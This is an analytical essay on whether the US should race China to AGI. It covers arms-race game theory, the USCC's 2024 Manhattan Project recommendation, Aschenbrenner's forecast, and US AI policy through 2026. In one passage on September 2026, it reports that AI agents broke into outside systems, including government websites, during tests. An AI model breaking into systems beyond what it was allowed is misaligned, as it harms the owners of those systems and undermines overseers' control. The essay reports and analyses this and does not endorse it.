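# The case for a United States national AGI project and the games it assumes

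## What games are used to describe an arms race, and how do they differ?

Advocates of a national AGI project describe the United States as being in a race with China to build artificial general intelligence, and they want the US government to lead the effort, as it led the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that produced the first atomic bombs. Since the 1950s, economists and scholars of international relations have analysed arms races with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what someone else chooses. The most commonly used games are the prisoner's dilemma, chicken and the trust dilemma. In all three, two rivals each choose whether to press on or refrain, but the games lead to very different advice.

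Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human ability across all or nearly all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence, sometimes abbreviated ASI, is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, though Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) note in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that researchers have not agreed on a definition. A decisive advantage is superiority great enough to defeat or coerce every rival, including one with nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that superintelligence would give a country this advantage over a nuclear power only by undermining that power's ability to credibly threaten retaliation.

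### Two countries, two moves

Suppose that the United States and China each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, between two moves. To race is to speed towards AGI at the expense of caution. To hold back is to refrain from doing so. Each country can then end up in one of four positions, and game theorists label the payoffs with letters:

- T, the temptation: it races alone.
- R, the reward: both hold back.
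- P, the punishment: both race.
- S, the sucker's payoff: it holds back alone.

How a country ranks these four payoffs determines which game it is in. The matrices below all use the same four numbers (5, 3, 2 and 0, higher being better) and differ only in where they place them. Each cell lists the American payoff first and the Chinese payoff second.

In these games, a dominant strategy is a move that serves a player better than the alternative whatever the rival does. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of moves from which neither side gains by changing its own move alone. The economist Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, explains that equilibrium matters for prediction because, if everyone believed a forecast that was not an equilibrium, somebody would have a reason to depart from it.

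### The prisoner's dilemma

The police suspect two people of a major crime but can prove only a minor one. If both stay silent, both get light sentences. If one talks, that one goes free and the other gets a very heavy sentence; if both talk, both get moderate ones. The ranking is T, R, P, S, and with Myerson's numbers it looks like this:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
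| **US races** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. The same is true for China, so racing is the dominant strategy for both countries, and the only Nash equilibrium is that both race. Each then gets 2, although each would get 3 if both held back. Better information about the other side's intentions would not help, because the United States would do better by racing even if it knew for certain that China would hold back.

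### Chicken

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other down the middle of a road. A driver who swerves alone loses face, and if neither swerves they crash. Chicken differs from the prisoner's dilemma in the order of the two worst outcomes. The ranking is now T, R, S, P, because crashing (P) is worse than swerving alone (S).

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 2, 5 |
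| **US races** | 5, 2 | 0, 0 |

Neither move is dominant. The game has two equilibria in which one country races and the other yields, and each country prefers the one in which the other yields. Mutual restraint is not stable, since either side could raise its payoff above 3 by racing. In a third equilibrium, both sides choose at random. With these payoffs, each races half the time, so both race one time in four.

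### The trust dilemma

The older name for this game is the stag hunt, after a story in Rousseau. A group of hunters can trap a stag and eat well if everyone stays at his post. Any one of them can run off after a passing rabbit, which is a poorer but surer meal, and then the stag escapes. The ranking is R, T, P, S, so each player does best when nobody defects.

| | China holds back | China races |
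|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **US races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

In this game, it is a Nash equilibrium for both sides to hold back, and also for both to race. Which one occurs depends on what each side expects the other to do. With the numbers above, holding back is the better choice if the chance that the rival will also hold back is more than one half. Myerson's version sets the payoff for racing alone at 4 instead of 3, which raises that threshold to two thirds. In his version, a country can prefer mutual restraint to every other outcome, including winning, and still race because it is only 60 per cent sure that its rival will hold back.

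*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives several reasons to doubt a rival who wants the same outcome. In the stag hunt, the other hunter may not understand the situation, may lack the self-control to ignore a passing rabbit, or may distrust a third member of the party. Voicing these suspicions increases the distrust.

### Two questions that tell the games apart

One can find out which game a country is in by asking its leaders what they would do if they were sure the rival would hold back, and what they would do if they were sure it would race. The first answer shows whether they rank T or R higher, and the second shows whether they rank P or S higher.

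| Game | Sure the rival holds back | Sure the rival races | Nash equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Race | Race | Both race |
| Chicken | Race | Hold back | One races, the other holds back |
| Trust dilemma | Hold back | Race | Both hold back, or both race |
| Harmony | Hold back | Hold back | Both hold back |

In the last row, holding back is best whatever the rival does. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, calls this harmony and gives the example of a pure economic liberal, who thinks open trade is best for a country even if every other country is protectionist. Roussel and colleagues apply the label to superintelligence, arguing that if leaders fear an uncontrolled system enough, racing gains them nothing even against a rival who races, and no treaty is needed.

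The test can't distinguish a prisoner's dilemma from what Oye calls deadlock, in which a country prefers a mutual race to mutual restraint. A country in either game would answer "race" to both questions. In deadlock the two sides have no shared interest for diplomacy to pursue, and Oye cites Harrison Wagner's warning that analysts who see a conflict should consider deadlock before asking why the two sides missed a chance to cooperate. To claim a prisoner's dilemma, one must therefore also show that both sides rank mutual restraint (R) above a mutual race (P).

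People who argue for a race do not always compare it with mutual restraint. Jervis found an example in a 1903 British army memorandum by W. G. Nicholson about railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Nicholson considered what would happen if Britain alone built a line (T), if Russia alone did (S), and if both did (P). If both built, Britain would waste money but otherwise be no worse off, while if Russia alone built, Britain would be much worse off, so on balance he favored building. He never mentioned the possibility that neither would build (R). Without a value for R, nobody can say whether Britain faced a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma.

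The two countries may also give different answers. In one situation that Roussel and colleagues describe, the leading country is confident enough of winning, and frightened enough of catastrophe, to pause, while the country behind sees its only chance and races.

### How fear changes the game

The security dilemma is Jervis's term for the fact that many of the ways a state makes itself safer make other states less safe. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could seize German colonies and trade, whether or not Britain intended that. The dilemma is not a fourth matrix, but it affects the games because one country's precaution makes its rival think it more likely to race, and may also worsen the rival's S, the payoff for holding back while the other side races. Jervis thinks the fear of S is the strongest force behind the dilemma. The American argument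 over a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb was about how bad S would be. Opponents believed that the country could survive a Soviet lead, while supporters believed that such a lead meant near-certain catastrophe.

Fear can also turn one game into another. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), the economist Schelling imagines a householder with a gun who meets an armed burglar on the stairs. Both would rather the burglar left quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. Schelling gives mutual restraint a value of 1, attacking by surprise 0.5, suffering a surprise attack −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. These payoffs form a trust dilemma. He then supposes that each side has some probability, known to both, of attacking through madness or a mistake even after deciding not to.

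If that probability is 20 per cent on each side and the other side decides on restraint, deciding on restraint is worth 0.64 and deciding to attack is worth 0.4, so restraint is still the better choice. At 80 per cent the values are 0.04 and 0.1, and the two players are in a prisoner's dilemma even though neither player's preferences have changed. In this model, the fears do not affect the decision until the probability reaches 50 per cent, and above that attack is certain. Schelling had instead expected the fears to feed on each other gradually.

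### Why the label matters for policy

Writers on AI disagree about which game describes an AI race. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a test of how language models behave in such games, classifies capability races as a prisoner's dilemma, brinkmanship as chicken and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. Katzke and Futerman class the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, and a model from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, covers both the prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma. A verbal description is seldom enough to identify a single game. When Cobben and colleagues had a language model match 604 AI risks to six classic games, with instructions to be inclusive, it matched the average risk to three of them.

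In a prisoner's dilemma, promises alone don't secure restraint, because each side would break its own even if it believed the other's. Somebody has to enforce restraint or change the payoffs. Oye's examples of changing the payoffs include buying defensive weapons instead of offensive ones, which reduces what a state could gain by attacking, and publicising an agreement, which increases the harm a state suffers by breaking it. Such steps can leave a state more exposed if its rival cheats. Repeated play can also encourage cooperation. In Myerson's example, two players meet in a prisoner's dilemma and then in a trust dilemma. A player who cheats in the first gains 2 points but loses 3 in the second, because the injured party no longer cooperates. Oye notes that repeated play works only where one round leaves the structure of later rounds intact, which a surprise attack does not. A race for a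 decisive advantage would presumably fail the same condition, since the winner could dictate what came next.

In Chicken, the driver who first commits to not swerving has the advantage. If one driver visibly throws away the steering wheel, the other must swerve or die. Schelling argued more generally that a bargainer can gain power by giving up the freedom to retreat. The risk is that both drivers may throw away the wheel. Repetition helps in the other two games but can do harm in Chicken, because each side then has to protect its reputation for not swerving.

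In a trust dilemma, each side wants to hold back but needs assurance that the other will too. Jervis recommends inspection, and breaking one large bargain into many small ones so that a single betrayal does little harm and is noticed early. He also recommends that each side reassure the other directly. When Khrushchev offered to withdraw his missiles from Cuba, for example, he told Kennedy that the Soviet Union knew it could not successfully attack the United States. A state that complies today can still change its mind, but inspection gives the other side some warning.

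Whether an act helps or backfires therefore depends on the game. If the United States loudly announces a crash programme in a game of chicken, and China believes the announcement, China yields. In a prisoner's dilemma, China was going to race anyway, so the announcement changes little. In a trust dilemma, the announcement removes China's only reason to hold back, and the United States loses the outcome it most prefers. Jervis similarly warns that coercing a rival that does not regard a mutual race as its worst outcome will probably fail at first and later convince the rival that it faces an aggressor.

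### What a two-by-two game leaves out

Real countries can do more than race or hold back. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two AI firms that can choose any speed, from zero to the maximum, and change it at any moment, while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the more advanced system is ahead of safety research, both firms share the risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Fudenberg and Koh compare perpetual racing with a pattern they call pacing, in which tied firms keep level with safety research, and a firm with a lead may go some distance beyond it and then pause. Only racing is an equilibrium when the risk is low, only pacing is when the risk is high, and both are in between. The middle case looks much like a trust dilemma. The model concerns firms, though Fudenberg and Koh think it might also apply to the United States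 and China. Unlike the matrices, it also accounts for firms hiding their progress for a time, which makes restraint harder to sustain.

In the matrices, both sides also move at once, so each has to guess what the other will do. A country that could survive holding back alone for a while can instead wait to see what its rival does and then respond, which Jervis counts among the main benefits of being hard to hurt. This works only if the country can recognise a breach, and the United States and the Soviet Union had quite different ideas of what violated the terms of détente.

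Finally, these games model each country as a single decision-maker. Oye observes that governments, unlike prisoners and drivers, have factions, and that arms suppliers and defence planners tend to resist cancelling a weapon even when the rival has given a good reason to cancel it. Roussel and colleagues make the same point about American parties, which must fight a presidential election every four years and so may choose a policy that the country, planning further ahead, would not.

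## What did the calls for a national AGI project ask for?

In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China put a national AGI project at the top of its recommendations. Five months earlier, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had predicted in *The Project* (2024) that the US government would end up running one whether or not anyone in Washington planned it. The commission's proposal was under 150 words, while Aschenbrenner's long essay gives dates, participants and a plan for the world afterwards, so it is the main source on how such a project might work.

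### The Commission's recommendation

Congress created the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) in October 2000 to report every year on how trade and economic ties with China affect American national security. The Commission is part of the legislative branch and can only advise. Its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) contains 32 recommendations, and the AGI project is first among the ten the Commission considered most important. All 12 members voted to submit the report, but they voted on it as a whole, so the result doesn't show how many would have backed the AGI project by itself.

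The Commission asks Congress to establish and fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and ..." AGI. It defines AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". (The USCC's *Recommendations*, the list on the Commission's website, has "usurp" instead of "surpass".) Because the two halves of this definition set different targets, officials running the programme could not tell from it when they had finished. A system that equalled people in every field would meet the first half, but to meet the second it would also have to beat the best mathematicians at mathematics and the best generals at strategy, which is close to what other writers call superintelligence.

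The Commission then lists two specific actions for Congress. The first is to give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority", with money for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. Congress usually funds agencies one year at a time. With multiyear authority, an agency can commit to several years of purchases, which gives a supplier a reason to build a plant or data centre that one year's orders would not justify. The Commission doesn't name a sum, a deadline or an agency to run the programme.

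The second action is to have the secretary of defense give AI goods a "DX Rating" under the Defense Priorities and Allocations System. These federal rules, based on the Defense Production Act of 1950, let the government move its orders to the front of a supplier's queue. An order with the ordinary rating, DO, goes ahead of unrated commercial orders, and an order rated DX goes ahead of both. The Defense Department reserves DX for the few programmes it considers most urgent. If AI had the rating, a company making chips or electrical transformers might have to fill the AGI project's orders first, even if that delayed a private customer or an ordinary weapons programme. The rating wouldn't fund those orders. The Commission would apply it to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" but doesn't list them.

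The Commission gives no argument in the recommendation itself. It doesn't say there what the United States would gain from AGI or what would happen if another country built it first, and it mentions China only in the title of the chapter the recommendation comes from. The report's introduction, which reviews Chinese conduct in 2024 over two pages, mentions AI once, in a list of industries that China hopes to dominate, and never mentions AGI. The commissioners had heard 59 witnesses at six hearings, including one on emerging technologies, so they may have had reasons they left out of the recommendation.

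Most of the other nine key recommendations would restrict trade or investment. One of them, on export controls, complements the AGI project because it would slow China down while the project sped up the United States. It would set up a task force to find ways to limit China's ability to obtain or develop advanced technologies that threaten American security.

### How two commissioners defended it

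Some of the missing argument came out in February 2025, when the news outlet Axios interviewed Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who had proposed the idea to his colleagues, and Randall Schriver, then the Commission's vice chair. Kuiken thought everyone was heading towards AGI and that it was critical for the United States to be "the first mover", but he didn't explain in the interview what the first mover would win. Aschenbrenner's answer is that superintelligence would make existing arsenals obsolete.

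Kuiken said the government would have to sign contracts with AI companies to carry out the project, and that the Commission had "sort of left that to the executive branch". He added that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme had also been contracts with industry. But a contract can leave the finished product with either the government or the company. Aschenbrenner points out that private companies help develop components for nuclear weapons but may never possess a complete one. The Commission doesn't say whether a company that built AGI under contract could keep it.

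Axios also asked whether the advances of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had made the matter more urgent. Kuiken replied that he had told his fellow commissioners to assume that China could surprise them at any time, and not to rely on the intelligence agencies to warn them. This is an argument for precaution, and it doesn't depend on evidence that China has an AGI programme. Its weakness is that no evidence could count against it, because even before a surprise, one would expect to see no sign of a Chinese effort.

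The interviewer then raised the fear that humans could lose control of AGI, and asked how the commissioners had taken it into account. Kuiken answered that he would rather the US government had this capability, and that he would take American democracy over the Chinese government "any day of the week". He added that there were definitely risks along the way and that people would have to confront them. His main reply compares an AGI under American control with one under Chinese control, but the question was about an AGI that nobody controls. If that danger is real, it exists whichever country builds the system, and a race to be first could make it worse if it leaves less time for caution.

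Asked about regulation, Schriver said he didn't think the Trump administration was "completely allergic" to rules for AI, and that he would worry more if the United States were complacent while China surged ahead.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast

*The Project* is one chapter of *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He gives most of his dates as pairs of years:

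- 2025 or 2026: AI earns big technology companies more than $100 billion a year and outdoes people with PhDs at raw problem-solving.
- 2026 or 2027: the mood in Washington turns sombre, and officials ask whether the country needs an AGI Manhattan Project.
- 2027 or 2028: companies train models on computing clusters that cost over $100 billion, and AI agents begin to automate software engineering widely.
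- Late 2026 to 2028: the government project gets under way. A few hundred researchers move to a secure location, and a trillion-dollar cluster goes up in record time.
- 2028 or 2029: an intelligence explosion is in progress, meaning that AI systems do the work of AI research and improve very quickly.
- 2030: superintelligence exists.

Aschenbrenner expects the government to act late and then suddenly, as it did in the covid pandemic. In late February 2020 few people took the virus seriously, and within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated trillions of dollars. He also draws on the example of the atomic bomb. After Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939, officials set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium, which achieved little at first. The physicist Enrico Fermi waited months and got only $6,000 for his research, and the full-scale effort began only in December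 1941. Aschenbrenner thinks the government will act on AI when leading scientists, executives and officials agree that AGI is close, and when the first frightening demonstrations arrive, such as an AI that helps novices make biological weapons or hacks critical systems by itself. The discovery that Chinese spies had penetrated American laboratories could also prompt the government to act.

He thinks the project might involve nationalization but doesn't have to. He expects something closer to the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture between the government, the cloud companies and the AI laboratories. The laboratories would agree to merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), and Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power. He calls this version "unprecedentedly privatized" for a weapon of mass destruction.

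Under Aschenbrenner's proposal, the core researchers would undergo extreme vetting and constant monitoring, work in rooms built for classified material, and have less freedom to leave than at a private company. He believes that China can easily steal the laboratories' algorithms and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system), and that no private company could withstand its full espionage effort. He would still tell Congress about the project. Most of Congress, and even the vice president, did not know about the Manhattan Project, and he suggests avoiding this by having the Senate confirm the AGI project's key officials.

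Aschenbrenner wants two circles of foreign partners. The inner circle would build superintelligence together, as the United States and Britain pooled their nuclear work under the secret Quebec Agreement during the Second World War. It would include Britain for DeepMind, the AI laboratory based there, Japan and South Korea for their chipmaking, and other NATO members and democracies for their industry. The outer circle could include non-democracies. The United States would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with its members and promise not to use it to attack them. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept safety rules. He models this offer on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries forgo nuclear weapons and can receive help with civilian nuclear power. Aschenbrenner doesn't say in this essay whether he would make the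 offer to China.

Aschenbrenner also wants the project to be far enough ahead of China that it can "spend some of our lead" on solving safety problems, for example by delaying a training run for three months when the warning signs are unclear. Separate companies would find this difficult because each would fear being overtaken by the others. He admits he is not confident that a government project would make such decisions well, but thinks the alternative is worse.

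### A forecast that is also a recommendation

Aschenbrenner insists that his main claim is "not normative, but descriptive". He predicts that the government will take charge, and he says it is still open whether this will turn out well. If no project appears by the end of 2028, his forecast will have failed, but neither that failure nor the appearance of a project would show whether a project was a good idea.

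But he also argues for the project. One part of the essay is headed "Why The Project is the only way", and he writes repeatedly of what "we will need" the government to do, from keeping out spies to controlling the chain of command. He calls the project the only sane option. He also uses his forecast as a reason to start early. If a government project is inevitable, he reasons, an earlier start seems better, because officials would have a couple of years to improve security and build a working organisation before the intelligence explosion. Readers who accept the forecast only have to decide when the project should start, but those who doubt it have to judge his separate arguments for government control on their own merits.

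| | The Commission | *The Project* |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Companies work under federal contracts; nothing on who owns the AGI | Laboratories merge, probably in a joint venture with cloud companies and the government; nationalization possible |
| Funding | Multiyear contracts and priority for supplies; no sum | Trillions of dollars from Congress |
| Secrecy | No provision | Secure site, vetting and monitoring of researchers; Senate confirms key officials |
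| Allies | None named for AGI | Inner coalition of democracies; wider group that trades restraint for benefits |
| End state | "U.S. AGI leadership" | Superintelligence by 2030, limits on other countries' projects, then private civilian uses |

The largest difference is in the last row. The Commission's goal is reached once the United States has AGI and is ahead. The Commission doesn't describe what the country would do next, or how China would respond to being second. For Aschenbrenner, getting there first is only the start of a dangerous period in which the United States must defend itself against new weapons, rebuild its armed forces and prevent hostile states from using superintelligence of their own. Companies would be free to develop civilian uses only after that, as Boeing used its experience with military bombers to build the 707 airliner. His plan therefore requires a much greater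 lead than the Commission's, one long enough to allow time for safety work and large enough to sustain an international agreement.

### Manhattan Project language in Washington

Since 2024 the US government has adopted the Manhattan Project comparison and the language of a race, but it has not announced a project to build AGI. In January 2025, according to a memo by the House Republican Policy Committee, President Trump ordered agencies to revoke or revise Biden-era requirements that he considered a burden on AI development. In July the White House followed with an AI Action Plan to speed up innovation, build infrastructure and lead in AI diplomacy and security. These measures helped private companies develop AI faster and left them in charge of that development.

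In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, cites the remark as an example of nuclear analogies that she thinks are misdirecting AI policy. Private companies were already running the race with their own money, so Wright's phrase is better evidence of how important he thought it was than of who he thought should direct it.

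On 24 November 2025, Trump signed *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), a presidential order stating that America was in a race for dominance in AI and needed an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025) reports that members of the administration compared the mission in scale to both the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme.

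But the order is about using AI for science and never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The Department of Energy must connect its supercomputers, commercial cloud computing and the government's scientific data in a single platform. Researchers will use it to train AI models for particular sciences and to build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate laboratory work. The energy secretary had 60 days to propose at least 20 problems for the mission to work on, in fields that include biotechnology, nuclear energy, critical materials and semiconductors. He had 270 days, until August 2026, to try to show the platform working on at least one. He must also report every year on results such as scientific advances, publications and prototypes.

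Nothing in the order requires anyone to build a general system or to beat China to one. Somebody might still see the mission as a step towards AGI, because AI that automates research could help to build better AI, and Trump includes faster "AI development" among the order's purposes. The order provides no new money, since a president cannot appropriate funds, and its main tasks depend on what Congress makes available. Companies take part through research agreements and partnerships, with rules on who owns the resulting inventions, and no laboratory has to merge with another.

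The Commission's emphasis has also shifted. Breaking Defense's coverage of its next annual report, published in November 2025, led with a large programme for quantum technology (*Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China*, 2025). The Commission still treated AI as part of the contest, warning about whoever leads in quantum technology "(and artificial intelligence)". The USCC's *2025 Comprehensive List of Recommendations* (2025) proposes a single body to enforce export controls, with access to intelligence and powers like those the Treasury uses for financial sanctions. Another summary of the report, *Tightening Export Controls Among Recommendations of Annual China Report*, describes a proposal to require tracking technology for advanced chips so that officials can detect their diversion to countries such as China. These measures are meant to hold China back,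 which was the other half of the 2024 approach.

Schriver was the Commission's chair and Kuiken its vice chair when the USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) came out on 18 November. The report has ten chapters, including one on how China collects and uses data and another on its attempt to control the "AI stack", the layers of technology from chips to finished models. No chapter title mentions AGI. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) counts 30 recommendations and names AI, chips and data security as the main themes.

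Kuiken had named a new priority in August, when the Commission released a study of Chinese data policy. The Commission warned that American companies had nearly used up the open internet as training material, while China was gathering data from factories and businesses that nobody can collect from websites. Kuiken told Reuters that the most important recommendation was for Congress to draw up a national data strategy, according to 观察者网's *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site. He may still support the single crash programme he proposed to build AGI, since a country could want both, but he now puts first a policy on data, which every AI developer needs.

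### Autumn 2026 and Aschenbrenner's dates

Aschenbrenner predicted that the project would start between late 2026 and 2028, so nothing that had happened by December 2026 could prove that prediction wrong. He also predicted that the mood in Washington would change first, in 2026 or 2027, and this has partly come true.

The change came in September 2026. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe a month dominated by arguments over whether to slow down the most advanced AI. AI companies disclosed that their agents had broken into outside systems, including government websites, during tests. These break-ins were a milder version of the hacking demonstrations Aschenbrenner had expected. Trump dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax" at the start of the month, but on 29 September he signed an accord with the heads of leading AI companies on the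 safety of the most advanced models.

So far, however, the alarm has not led Washington to ask for an AGI Manhattan Project, as Aschenbrenner predicted it would. Instead, the head of the AI company Anthropic called on the industry to slow down. Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged to do so, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. In the Senate, members disputed two safety bills, which Republicans stopped from being fast-tracked.

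On the same day as the accord, Trump ordered the government to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The new term is "Super Intelligence", or "SI", according to Free Press Journal's *Donald Trump Announces Creation of ‘Super Intelligence Task Force’*. Official documents can therefore use "Super Intelligence" for any AI, including systems far less capable than what researchers mean by superintelligence. Five days later, Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force on AI. Its members include the vice president, the defense secretary and the Treasury secretary, according to Ruberry (2026), *Trump unveils AI task force*. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead it. The task force has 120 days, until the start of February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of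 AI and on what the federal government's responsibility should be.

Someone sympathetic to Aschenbrenner could compare this body to the Advisory Committee on Uranium, which also came first and did little for a while. The intelligence director's role fits Aschenbrenner's prediction that the national security state would become involved. But the Force has been acting more like a regulator. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), it has given frontier AI developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

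According to Hashim and colleagues, the three main proposals on frontier AI in Congress would each set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues say the Trump administration already does in effect. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and has no binding federal safety standards.

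The strongest proposal is the SAFE AI Act, a draft from two Democrats and one Republican in the House. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally. It would also allow officials to make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and keep meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think officials could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research, which Aschenbrenner expects to be under way in 2028 or 2029. Most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to come into force, so even if it passed early in 2027, they would start in the second half of 2028.

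None of the three proposals is law, and none, as described, would pay for an American AGI. All three leave development to private companies and give the government power to stop it. Aschenbrenner considered regulation but thought it too slow for an intelligence explosion, in which the situation might change every week. The 18-month delay supports his view that regulation is slow, but a government project might be no quicker to set up, since Congress would have to approve that too.

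Public ownership of AI companies has come up in Washington, but as a way to spread the wealth that AI creates. In August 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* gave lawmakers background on the government taking shares in these companies. A government could own shares for that purpose without directing any research or keeping it secret.

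Aschenbrenner's central forecast, that the government will be in charge "one way or another", is loose enough that a generous reader could count release approvals and compulsory audits as a beginning. His more specific predictions are easier to check. He expects that by the end of 2028 the leading laboratories will have merged, their core researchers will be working at a secure site, and Congress will have appropriated trillions of dollars. In December 2026 the laboratories were still separate companies, and the serious bills before Congress sought to restrain them.

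## What has to be true for the first AGI to decide the contest?

The Commission recommended a race to AGI without giving an argument for it, and Aschenbrenner spread his argument over several essays. Put in order, the case for racing has six premises:

1. The United States could build AGI soon, within years rather than generations.
2. AGI would lead quickly to superintelligence.
3. The first country to control superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage.
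4. Coming second would be intolerable for the United States.
5. A rival is racing to AGI, or soon will be.
6. Racing would make the United States more likely to come first.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reconstruct the same view before criticising it. Its four main assumptions are that AGI is feasible soon, that a country gains a decisive advantage if it controls AGI while its competitors do not, that national security depends on which country gains that advantage, and that somebody else is racing or likely to race. They treat a rapid jump from AGI to superintelligence as a supporting argument, because AGI might be powerful enough by itself. The argument also needs racing to raise the chance of coming first, a premise they don't list and that could be false. If China can copy each American model soon after it exists, an American sprint brings AGI closer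 for both countries and does little to extend the American lead.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention two further arguments for speed. AGI could cure diseases and raise incomes, so people would benefit from having it sooner, and safety researchers may need advanced systems to learn how to control them. Both would be reasons to hurry even if the United States had no rival, so neither helps show that the first AGI would decide a contest.

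The case depends mostly on the winner gaining a decisive advantage. Aschenbrenner fears that a dictator with superintelligence could rule through robot police and soldiers that never disobey, and so end the threat of coups and revolts. He admits that he doesn't know what China's leaders would do with such power, and that they might behave responsibly towards other countries. On this view, second place is intolerable because the loser would have to rely on the winner's goodwill, but that is true only if the winner's advantage is decisive.

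### From AGI to superintelligence

Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, was an early critic of Aschenbrenner's dates, arguing that language models could not reason about unfamiliar problems, that good training data might run out by about 2028, and that nobody knew how to stop models from inventing facts. Most of this is now out of date. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, in March 2024 the company's models could complete, about half the time, software tasks that take a person about four minutes. Two years later, they could do the same with tasks that take 12 hours. Kannegieter is still right about why the dates matter. If AGI is three years away, a government can justify almost anything to get there first, while a decade would leave time for safety research and for building trust between countries.

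A quick jump from AGI to superintelligence would require the intelligence explosion that Aschenbrenner predicts. The most direct evidence on this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing staff. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's main estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, with AI assistance accounting for some 80 per cent of the acceleration. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and it falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning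 in full.

A doubled pace would become an explosion if the acceleration compounds, and Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, though she calls this extrapolation naive. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation.

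In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested a skill that AI researchers had long regarded as their own, choosing which experiment to run next. They gave 20 models and 24 human experts the same eight research problems and the same computing budget, with a separate AI system doing all the coding. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing as the best expert to reach the same result. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But the quality of their final results, regardless of how much computing they used, had not begun to improve any faster.

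When Jaffe and Sherburn put the efficiency trend into an existing forecasting model, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They chose problems with quick feedback and easily checked answers, which may make the models look more capable than they are. The *Technical primer* published in November 2026 by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and that progress could slow down as well as speed up. Wen's survey of the research, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), found that some systems can improve the way they improve themselves, but only in limited settings. A fast jump to superintelligence therefore looks more likely than it did when Aschenbrenner wrote, though nobody has yet shown that AI self-improvement sustains itself.

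### The Gulf War argument

Aschenbrenner begins his case for a decisive advantage, in the chapter of *Situational Awareness* just before *The Project*, with the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army. The American-led coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery, and the Iraqis had had time to dig in. An attacker normally needs three to five times as many soldiers to defeat a dug-in force. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, and Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in technology such as guided munitions, early stealth aircraft, and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms.

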